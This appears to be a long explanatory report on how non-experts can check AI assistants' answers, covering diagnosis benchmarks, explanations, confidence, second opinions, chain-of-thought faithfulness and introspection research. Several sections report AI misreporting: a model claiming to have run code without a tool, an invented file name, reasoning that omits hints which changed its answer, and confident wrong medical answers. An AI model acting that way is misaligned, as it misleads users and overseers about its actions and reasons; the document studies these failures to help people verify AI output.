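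The teacher could test the site with dozens of ordinary names and never notice the problem. A customer called O'Brien might then get an error message, because the site reads the apostrophe as the end of the name. The teacher would see this as a minor bug affecting Irish surnames, while a programmer would recognise it as a probable security hole.

Other flaws are easy to confirm once someone explains where to look. Suppose the address of a booking page ends in "booking=1041", and the site checks that the visitor has logged in but not that booking 1041 is theirs. The teacher can log in as one customer, change the number to 1040, and see whether another customer's name and phone number appear. As with ordinary bugs, a specific report of a flaw is easier to check than an assurance that there are none, so a list of attacks to try on their own site is more useful to the teacher than an answer to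 "Is my website secure?"

Waiting to see what happens doesn't help much either. A website that has gone a year without an obvious break-in may be secure, but it may also be that no attacker has tried yet, or that someone has copied the customer list without leaving any sign the teacher would notice.

### When the assistant is more accurate than the checker

The usual advice for questions like these is to ask a professional. This makes sense if the professional is more likely to be right than the assistant, but in some tests that is no longer true.

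In October 2026, *Science* published a Microsoft study of a system called MAI-DxO. Nori and colleagues had described an earlier version of the system and the test in 2025. They converted 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. Each began with a few sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI asked questions and ordered tests before committing to one diagnosis. A separate language model held the case file and gave a finding only in response to a specific request. If the file lacked a test result, this model made up one that fitted the case, so that a missing result would not reveal which tests mattered.

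Another model scored the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A score of at least 4 counted as correct and meant that the patient's treatment would have been largely the same. In MAI-DxO, one language model played a panel of five doctors. One doctor kept a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another chose tests, and a third looked for evidence against the leading diagnosis.

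EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results of the published version. MAI-DxO got 83% of the very hard cases right. Doctors got 36% right with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO got 80% right and doctors got 47%.

A main objection to the 2025 version was that doctors had no references. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) criticised it for testing only 21 generalist doctors and cutting them off from textbooks, colleagues and other things that doctors normally rely on. Judging by the newer figures, references do help, but they closed less than a quarter of the gap. The objection about colleagues still stands, because the published study compared the AI with individual doctors, not specialist teams.

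If patients brought these cases to a generalist and always followed the generalist's own diagnosis, they would be right 36% of the time instead of 83%. But a doctor can also review the assistant's diagnosis, which is a different task from finding one. Let *a* be the assistant's accuracy, *d* the doctor's detection rate, *f* the doctor's false alarm rate, and *r* the chance that the doctor finds the right diagnosis after rejecting a wrong one. If every false alarm loses a correct diagnosis, the review improves accuracy when

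(1 − *a*) × *d* × *r* > *a* × *f*.

The table shows how few false alarms are tolerable if a doctor catches half of the assistant's errors. It uses the doctors' scores in the study for *r*. This is generous to the doctors, because the cases the assistant gets wrong are probably harder than average for them too.

| Cases | Assistant's accuracy | Doctor's success after rejecting an error | Highest false alarm rate at which review still helps |
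|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 83% | 36% | 3.7% |
| Typical emergency | 80% | 47% | 5.9% |
| Typical emergency, with an imaginary weaker assistant | 50% | 47% | 23.5% |

A doctor can misjudge nearly a quarter of the weaker assistant's correct diagnoses and still do more good than harm, but has to be right about almost all of the stronger assistant's. The calculation is too harsh in one way, because a doctor who doubts a correct diagnosis will often order another test, which may confirm it. It also treats all mistakes as equal, although catching a missed heart attack may do more good than several false alarms do harm.

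Lay readers in the study by Shekar and colleagues detected about 13% of wrong answers and falsely flagged about 5% of correct ones. If users rejected answers at those rates from an assistant that is right 83% of the time, they would reject about two wrong answers and four correct ones in every 100. They would do better to accept everything, even if every justified rejection led to the right diagnosis. The rates come from different questions and an old model, so this calculation is only illustrative, but it shows that telling people to be more suspicious can make their decisions worse if they have no good way to act on the suspicion.

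Doctors may also reject AI advice for the wrong reasons. One warning sign is that doctors who knew the answers came from AI rated them lower than doctors who didn't know, although the two groups were different doctors.

An AI assistant may not be right 83% of the time for a patient at home, because in the simulation the AI could order a scan and get the result. A chatbot usually has only what the user types, and the user may leave out the symptom that matters. King, the Microsoft executive, made a similar point about older tests of medical AI: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." A doctor can press on the patient's abdomen, notice that they are pale and send them for a blood test. In many everyday cases, this extra evidence is a better reason to see a professional than the professional's superior judgement.

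A sensible approach is to let the doctor examine the patient first, then mention the assistant's suggestion and ask what would rule it out. Suppose the assistant suggests histoplasmosis, a fungal lung infection that a family doctor in Europe may never have seen. The doctor might not have thought of it, but can ask whether the patient has travelled to an area where it is common and order a test. Testing for a named diagnosis takes much less expertise than finding it among thousands, and the result is evidence independent of both the assistant and the doctor's first impression.

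Evidence from real patients is still limited. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a study in which an OpenAI model diagnosed 67% of cases correctly or nearly correctly from medical profiles and patient histories, compared with 55% for doctors. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), epocrates' summary for clinicians of a *Science* study that included real emergency cases, suggests that doctors use such models for second opinions until researchers have tested them on new patients as they arrive. Microsoft's results don't show whether patients would end up healthier either. EconoTimes reports that the company plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors working independently.

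### What one outcome shows

People often judge advice by what happens after they follow it. Suppose an assistant recommends a cream for a rash, and the rash disappears within a week. If 90% of such rashes clear up in a week anyway, and 95% would do so with an effective cream, then the recovery should raise someone's confidence that the cream works from 50% to only about 51%.

Goldman says that novices can confirm an expert's advice by seeing a treated patient or machine recover "faster than untreated systems do". The comparison with untreated cases is essential, but a single patient can't make it. If their rash clears after they use a cream, they don't know whether it would have cleared as quickly without it. It is a much better test if a car that hasn't started for a week starts as soon as a mechanic replaces the battery, because cars rarely start working again by themselves.

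The missing comparison is a bigger problem for legal and personal advice. An assistant might tell someone that their former employer can't enforce a non-compete clause. They take a job with a competitor and nobody sues. The assistant may have been right, or the employer may not have noticed, or may have decided that a lawsuit would cost too much. Someone who moves to another city on an assistant's advice and is happy there doesn't learn whether they would have been happier staying where they were.

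Chance can hide the quality of advice even when the outcome is clear. An assistant that predicts whether a share will rise or fall over the next month may have skill and be right 60% of the time, or have none and be right 50% of the time. If the user initially thinks both are equally likely, one correct prediction multiplies the odds of skill by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, which raises the probability from 50% to about 55%. If the assistant gets 60 out of 100 independent predictions right, the probability rises to 88%. At one prediction a month, 100 predictions would take more than eight years, and the assistant's developer would have replaced the model long before then.

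A long streak of correct predictions can also arise by chance when many people are asking. If a million users each ask for ten predictions that are no better than coin tosses, about 1,000 of them will see all ten come true. To each of those users, the track record looks excellent, but someone who sees the results for all million users will know that it was luck.

A scored record avoids this by including every prediction, written down before the outcome was known. It works best if the predictions are probabilities. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

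Suppose 20 out of 100 events happen. One assistant gives each event a 20% chance. Another gives 20 events an 80% chance, of which 16 happen, and the other 80 events a 5% chance, of which four happen. Both are well calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as their stated probabilities suggest. But the second has a better Brier score, a measure of forecast error (0.07 versus 0.16, where lower is better), because only its forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. A user who saw a single forecast from each would have little idea which assistant was better.

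Someone who wants advice on changing careers can ask for predictions that can be checked later. "You have a 70% chance of getting a place on a nursing course by September" is easier to score than "You would enjoy nursing", especially if the assistant has made hundreds of similar forecasts for other applicants. The score would show how far to trust its estimate of getting a place, but not whether this person should become a nurse.

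## Explanations, confidence statements and second opinions from AI

People who can't judge an AI's answer themselves can ask the assistant to explain it or say how sure it is, or they can ask a different assistant the same question. These steps make the answer checkable only if they produce evidence that the person can test.

Suppose an assistant tells a tenant that the landlord should have returned the deposit by 2 April. The tenant asks why, and the assistant replies that the law protects tenants from unreasonable delays. This makes the answer sound better but gives the tenant nothing to check. A more useful explanation would be that clause 14 of the lease gives the landlord 30 days, and that the tenant moved out on 3 March. The tenant can read clause 14 and count the days. These checks don't show whether the explanation reflects how the model arrived at its answer.

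### Measuring whether an explanation exposes errors

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a metric called error verifiability, which measures how well explanations help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. A reader judges each answer twice, once from the question and answer alone and once with the explanation as well. The researchers then sort the answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether the reader judged it correctly without the explanation.

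| Answer | Judgement from the answer alone | What a good explanation does | Score of a reader who now accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | Exposes the error | 0 |
| Wrong | Rejected | Leaves the reader unconvinced | 0 |
| Right | Rejected | Changes the reader's mind | 1 |
| Right | Accepted | Keeps the reader's confidence | 1 |

Each group's score is the share of its answers that the reader judges correctly with the explanation. Error verifiability is the average of the four scores. A reader who accepts every answer gets (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5, as does one who rejects every answer or tosses a coin.

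The equal weights matter because most answers are right. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer will also be right 90% of the time, without catching a single error. But a fairly good score can still hide a weakness. Suppose an explanation exposes 30% of the errors a reader had missed, but leads them to accept 20% of those they had caught. If it also leads them to accept 70% of the right answers they had doubted, and they keep accepting 95% of the right answers they had already accepted, the score is (0.30 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.95) / 4 ≈ 0.69.

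Zhu and colleagues tested the idea on 19 undergraduates and 40 answers to competition maths problems. Each student judged eight answers with an explanation and eight different ones without. The students were right 83.6% of the time from the answer alone and 80.9% of the time with the explanation. That is a difference of four judgements out of 152 in each condition, which is far too few to show that explanations did harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

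These students had passed a maths test and could work out many of the problems themselves, so they had little to gain from the explanations. Three small AI models gained more: when they had to judge an answer without working through the problem, their accuracy rose from 55.0% to 84.8% with the explanation. Readers can test the steps of a maths explanation one by one, but an explanation of a legal or medical answer often consists of more claims they can't check.

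The rest of the results come from those three AI models acting as readers. Their judgements agreed only moderately with the students' (Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), so the results are a rough guide to how people would react.

### More accurate models were not easier to check

Zhu and colleagues compared seven models on five sets of questions. The most accurate models tended to have the lowest error verifiability, mainly because readers missed more of their errors. The researchers also followed two smaller models through training. In one, a stage that teaches the model to write answers people prefer made errors harder to spot. Its explanations exposed 71.7% of the school arithmetic errors that readers missed from the answer alone before that stage, and 60.2% after it.

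Zhu and colleagues suspect that this kind of training makes the explanations of wrong answers more convincing. Another possible reason is that better models stop making the obvious mistakes first, so the remaining ones are harder to catch. A model that is harder to check can still leave its users with fewer errors. If a model makes 20 errors in 100 answers and the reader catches 70% of them, six get through. If a better model makes five and the reader catches only half, two or three get through.

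Rewriting explanations in a more structured, formal or simple style did not reliably help. On school arithmetic, all three styles lowered the score for every model tested. Two other methods worked, and both added information:

- **Reflect-and-rephrase** compares an answer with several other responses to the same question, then rewrites the explanation to point out where they disagree. It raised the maths scores by 0.02 to 0.08 but did not consistently help with factual questions.
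- **Oracle-rephrase** has a stronger model check each factual claim and mark the ones it considers false or cannot verify. It raised the scores on factual questions by 0.03 to 0.09.

These are modest gains on scores that started between about 0.63 and 0.78. A user can imitate the first method by asking the same question in several new chats and comparing the answers. The second method relies on the stronger model being right, but its marks show the user which sentences to check.

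### Explanations persuade, sources can correct

In a larger experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) asked 308 US adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered every question and was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

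| Added to the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When Theta gave an answer without an explanation or sources, people agreed with it more if it was wrong than if it was right, because the researchers had picked questions most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. Theta's links all led to real, relevant pages, but in Li and Aral's experiment, described earlier, even invalid references raised trust.

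Persuasion can improve accuracy when an assistant is usually right. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, they would have answered 72% of the questions correctly with an explanation and 69% with sources. The explanation would have done better only because it persuaded people to follow Theta, without helping them notice when Theta was wrong.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, even people who had clicked answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who hadn't. Some of that difference may reflect the kind of person who clicks.

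Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, an explanation from Theta gave Brazil more than two thirds of South America's population, but its figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent imply about half. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. Readers can therefore sometimes detect an error by checking an explanation for contradictions.

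Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's science agency CSIRO, compared three kinds of help. They asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three passages that best matched the AI's answer, and a third had an explanation that, according to the instructions, came from a different AI that would check the answer.

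| Help | Time per correct judgement | Correct judgements | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | about 81% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | about 40% | about 2% |

The last two columns are estimates based on how often each group was correct and how often it accepted the AI's answer. The three groups were about equally accurate overall, but people with the AI explanation missed more than half of the errors. They were also just as confident as the other groups.

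The experiment is a harsh test of AI explanations because the researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though its output sometimes included objections anyway. Without that instruction, the model might have exposed many more errors, since it had the whole article to work from. The experiment does show what can happen when a user asks a model why an answer is right instead of whether it is right.

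The passages worked well because they were the article's own words. Users can judge them without trusting the AI or simple search program that chose them. But three passages may leave out something important. For answers that summarised or listed several points, people seemed to do best with the full article.

### Longer answers and stated confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examines how people judge an assistant's confidence from its wording. Across the experiments, 301 participants read a model's answer with an explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to the answer, which users don't normally see. In an illustration from the paper, the model's probability is 46% and the reader's estimate is 95%.

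People generally overestimated how accurate the answers were, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Part of the overestimate may come from the researchers' deliberate inclusion of many questions on which the models had low confidence. As a result, the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and participants may reasonably have expected better. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why longer explanations made people more confident.

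The same team then had the models open their explanations with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence, matching their internal confidence. This narrowed the calibration gap, which UC Irvine (2025) describes in its summary of the study as the difference "between what LLMs know and what people think they know". People also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Cautious wording can help only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, and newer results on this are discouraging. Zhu and colleagues ranked answers by three measures of the model's confidence and rewrote the least confident ones to sound uncertain. This helped readers very little, and no more than making every answer sound uncertain. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared the confidence that GPT-4.1 mini stated with whether it was right on 39 graduate-level science questions.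 The rank correlation was only 0.21, with a margin of error that included zero.

Some current assistants express no doubt on questions that are too hard for them. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) tested seven consumer assistants, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 32 real medical cases, most with X-rays. Doctors had picked cases they expected to mislead an AI. Only 47 of the 224 answers passed, and the researchers report that the failing ones expressed no uncertainty. Patients therefore can't assume that an assistant has read an X-ray correctly because it sounds confident.

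### Asking the same assistant again

Users can measure an assistant's confidence by repeating a question, without relying on the assistant's own statements about it. If the answers vary, the assistant is probably guessing. Ding tested whether consistent answers are correct, using results from 53 people who each asked a model a set of questions 50 times. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 40 times out of 50 in 77% of the tests, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong.

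GPT-4.1's most common answer was right in 48% of all the tests, and in 52% of those where it kept repeating the same answer. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, when asked to reason step by step, was right 58% of the time overall and 72% of the time when it was this consistent. Both models are old, and newer ones would get more of these questions right, but the results show that consistency can be very weak evidence that an answer is right.

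Pushing back in the same chat also seems to have little effect on people's answers. Before the Theta experiment, Kim, Vaughan and their co-authors watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then had them try again with follow-up requests such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". People gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. They became more confident in 19 cases and less confident in eight.

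### When two AIs agree

A second opinion from another company's assistant is less useful the more often both assistants are wrong together. Suppose two assistants each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of questions. If the second is also wrong on 60% of the questions the first gets wrong, both will be wrong on 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%.

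| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 86 |
| Only the first wrong | 9 | 4 |
| Only the second wrong | 9 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 6 |

If the models' errors are independent, they agree on 82 questions and are wrong on one of them, so an answer they agree on has about a 1.2% chance of being wrong. If their errors are correlated, they agree on 92 and are wrong on six, so the chance is about 6.5%. The first model's answer had a 10% chance of being wrong before the user asked the second, so agreement still helps, but much less than it would if the errors were independent.

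On the same figures, a user who rejects the first answer whenever the two models disagree will reject 90% of wrong first answers if the models' errors are independent, and 40% if they are correlated. The user will also reject 10% of correct first answers in the independent case and about 4% in the correlated case.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured something close to the correlated case in GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model correctly picked the better of two responses in 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time. A majority vote of the three was right in 93.3% of cases, compared with about 98% if their errors had been independent.

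Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which would make several good models look wrong at once. Judging responses is also a different task from answering a patient's question. But Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which looked at 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

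This makes it hard to find a good second opinion. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models were largely unrelated to those of small open-weight models, which anyone can download, but the small models were right only about 66% of the time. If a model that is right 92% of the time and one that is right 66% of the time make independent errors, they will disagree on 37% of questions. About six out of seven of those disagreements will be false alarms, in which the better model was right.

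Asking many models and taking the majority answer has similar limits. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help.

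The majority answer is still useful to people who don't know which model is best. The 15 models were right about 75% of the time on average, and the majority answer was clearly more accurate than a model chosen at random. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a user can't tell which one.

Agreement between AI models can be strong evidence that an answer is right in some subjects. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a test of four models from different families. All four agreed on a wrong answer to 6 of 198 hard science problems and to none of 530 maths problems. In one of the six, a chemistry problem, every model gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave it per gram. When models have learned the same conventions, asking another model is unlikely to reveal that the question called for a different one.

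On the hardest questions, agreement among assistants may even favor the wrong answer. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, a majority of the seven assistants chose the same wrong option in 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases. Because the doctors had chosen cases to mislead an AI, this result doesn't show how often assistants agree on a wrong answer about everyday complaints. But a patient with an unusual condition wouldn't know that their case was a misleading one.

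### When a second AI finds the error

A second assistant can be much more useful if it has evidence the first one lacked. One of the questions on Colombian law depended on a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling that was probably too recent for the models to have learned about, and only 1 of the 15 models got it right. Asking more models without internet access would mostly have produced more wrong answers. An assistant that searched the web could have found and linked to the ruling, and a user who read Spanish could then have checked the answer against it.

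The Theta experiment gives a rough measure of this effect. ChatGPT wrote Theta's answers and explanations, but the links came from the search engine Perplexity. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding Perplexity's links reduced the share of people who agreed with that answer from 78.2% to 68.2%. In effect, one AI had found pages that contradicted the other. Several participants wrote that they trusted the pages more than Theta when the two conflicted.

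In the earlier sessions, one participant asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT's answer assumed the wrong board size. The participant accepted it at first, then checked the sources and corrected the mistake. This only required looking up a fact about the board, not finding an error in the arithmetic.

A user who wants an independent second opinion can give another assistant the original question without the first answer, and ask for links. Pasting in the first answer and asking for an explanation of it may only produce a better argument for the same mistake. If the two answers differ, the user can look up the point of disagreement, such as a date or the size of a board.

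Search did not give Perplexity much of an advantage on the medical cases, though. It was one of seven assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested, and it passed 7 of the 32 cases, about as many as the others. Web pages can explain what a fracture looks like, but someone still has to find it on the patient's X-ray.

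## What an assistant says about itself, and patterns one user cannot see

A user can catch a wrong date by asking a second assistant with web access, but the second assistant can't check the first one's claims about whether it read all 40 pages of a contract, whether its provider will keep the conversation, or why it recommended one hotel over another. Any evidence for these claims is in the software around the model, the provider's records, or the model's own computation. A single user also can't see patterns that appear only across many users' conversations, such as a bias towards one brand.

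The table sorts some typical self-reports by the evidence that could confirm them.

| What the assistant says | What could confirm it | Who can look |
|---|---|---|
| "I ran the tests" | A log from the software that ran them | The user, if the product shows it |
| "This chat is not stored" | The provider's servers and backups | The provider, or an auditor with access |
| "I chose this hotel for its location" | Replies to many slightly altered requests | Researchers, or a patient user |
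| "I'm 90% sure" | How often such answers turn out to be right | Anyone with a large scored sample |
| "I enjoyed this conversation" | No agreed evidence | Nobody so far |

### Claims about actions and data

An assistant usually runs a program or opens a file by writing a request that other software carries out. If that software keeps a log and the product displays it, the user has evidence that did not come from the model. Text in the reply that looks like test results is much weaker evidence, because a language model can write it without running anything.

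Models sometimes report actions they did not take. In 2025, researchers at the nonprofit Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. It still claimed to have run Python programs, and in one conversation it said it had done so on a laptop. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a related case, in which a model invented a file name when it requested an action from another program. The model's instructions told it to reply with the request and "NO other text". When the researchers removed that rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing.

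A user without a log can still test some of these claims. They can rerun the tests, or ask the assistant for the last sentence of the contract and compare it with the original. A wrong sentence is a strong sign that the assistant did not read to the end. If the sentence is correct, the assistant had access to the last page but may still have overlooked some clauses.

Claims about data handling are harder to test. A model normally can't inspect its provider's servers, so its claim that a chat is not stored comes from its training or its instructions. A user can test for storage by mentioning a cat with an unusual name in one chat and asking about the cat in another. If the assistant gives the name, the system stored it. If not, the provider may still have the conversation somewhere the assistant can't search. The company's privacy policy is a better source than the chat, but it is still the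 company's own account. To confirm that a conversation is gone, someone has to examine the servers and backups.

### Does the stated reasoning match what drove the answer?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. It reads like a record of how the model reached its conclusion. Researchers test this by planting a hint and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did so in four steps:

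1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question, but answers C when given a hint, and its reasoning for C discusses only chemistry. That reasoning may sound convincing, but it leaves out the hint, which apparently changed the answer.

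According to Young, Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 and found that models followed such cues without mentioning them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young extended the test to 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of these. That rate depended on the kind of hint and ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, but bigger models were not consistently better.

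| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The two hints that models acknowledged least are also the closest to everyday use, where people often tell an assistant what it said last week or what their doctor thinks.

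The exact percentages are less certain than they look. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double the earlier 39%, probably in part because the new hints were more explicit and the AI model that judged the reasoning was more lenient. Another way of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. Young also ran each version of a question only once, so some answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint, in which case there was no influence for the reasoning to disclose.

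A larger problem is that users who read only the final answer often won't learn about the hint, even when the reasoning mentions it. A rough keyword search found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but a simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

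Written reasoning is more trustworthy on problems the model can't solve without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found this. A model may need to write down intermediate results to multiply two long numbers, but it can pick the professor's answer without writing anything. The paper also cites evidence that models can keep producing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

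### Testing a reason by changing the question

If an assistant says that it chose a hotel for its location, the user can test this by describing the same hotel in a less convenient place and seeing whether the recommendation changes. The user needs more than one reply to each version, because assistants often answer the same question differently.

Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of test. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 model explained a short piece of code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) gives whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 replies, usually giving it as 2 to 9. An AI investigator then renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which didn't change what the code did. With the new names, Gemma made the mistake in only 1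 of 30 replies, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

A full investigation involved 5 to 15 such edits and cost about $1 to $2. The researchers also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped another AI predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. Training a model on the results of past experiments made it better at predicting its own reactions to new edits, so self-reports of this narrow kind may improve. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words had mixed results.

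An ordinary user could run 60 chats about a hotel, but can edit only their own part of the prompt. The cause of the invented file name was in the system prompt, the instructions that the company deploying an assistant writes and that users often can't see, so no change to the user's message would have revealed it.

### Can a model observe its own states?

Some researchers ask whether models have any access to their own computation beyond what an observer could infer from the text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this at Anthropic by changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. He subtracted the activations for a comparison prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters to get a pattern that represents "all caps". He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking the model whether it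 noticed an injected thought.

Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed an injected concept, which seemed related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything that could have given the answer away. The two best models, Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. Both are old models now, and Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable", but the correct names are hard to explain as lucky guesses.

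In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a reply by Opus 4.1 where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intentional. This suggests that the model drew on its earlier internal state to judge whether it had meant to say the word, which is a form of introspection. The injection also led the model to claim it had intended a word that Lindsey had put there.

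*Latent Introspection* (2026) found that a much smaller model, which outside researchers can inspect, could also detect injected concepts, especially with a better prompt. But *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that injecting a concept made the models it tested more likely to answer "yes" to any question, even ones unrelated to injected thoughts. That bias fully explained their apparent success on yes-or-no tests.

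Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a different objection. A model that reports an injected thought may be detecting only that something is unusual. They added a condition that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt alone, without altering its activations. Four models still often reported an injection, even when told to distinguish the two situations. They argue that real self-monitoring requires a model to represent its own states, not just react to them. A simple program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeds a threshold could be very accurate without representing its own states.

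In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed a model nine sentences, altered its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The model was right 89.6% of the time when the researchers made a strong change in its first layer, but only 37.7% when they made the same change six layers later. A simple statistical classifier identified the altered sentence from the model's activations 99.1% of the time, and did better than chance even on an untrained version of the model. The change evidently leaves an obvious trace, so detecting it doesn't show that a model can report why it recommended a hotel.

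*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. It also describes psychology experiments from the 1970s in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the real causes. We usually still give some weight to people's accounts of their motives, but we compare those accounts with what they do. It makes sense to treat an assistant's account of itself the same way.

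When an assistant says it has a feeling, there may be no behaviour to check the claim against. Language models learn from text in which people often describe their feelings, so a model could write "I enjoyed this conversation" whether or not it felt anything. If it is equally likely to write the sentence in both cases, the sentence is no evidence either way by Goldman's rule for expert testimony. A denial has the same weakness, because developers can train a model to deny having feelings. Lindsey's experiments don't address whether AI systems have subjective experience, and he notes that models often add details about their supposed experiences that nobody can verify.

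Some statements of intention are easier to verify. If an assistant says "I'll remind you on Friday," the user can check on Friday whether it did. The user has no similar way to check "I only want what's best for you," and a company could have instructed the assistant to sell something.

### Why one answer cannot reveal a pattern

Suppose two brands of running shoe suit customers equally well, but an assistant recommends brand A 60% of the time instead of 50%. Each customer gets a sensible recommendation, so checking the answers one by one will never expose the bias.

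A user could ask for the same advice repeatedly in new chats and count. With ten chats, a fair assistant would recommend the same brand seven or more times about a third of the time (34%), so a 7–3 split means very little. Statisticians usually design a test so that it flags a fair assistant only 5% of the time and catches a biased one 80% of the time. These correspond to a false alarm rate and a detection rate. For a 60% bias, the number of independent trials needed is about

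(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. In 194 trials, a fair assistant would recommend brand A 97 times on average, and chance alone would seldom take the count above 110. An assistant that recommends brand A 60% of the time would average 116. Halving the difference from 50% roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to detect a bias.

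| True rate for brand A | Trials needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | about 20 |

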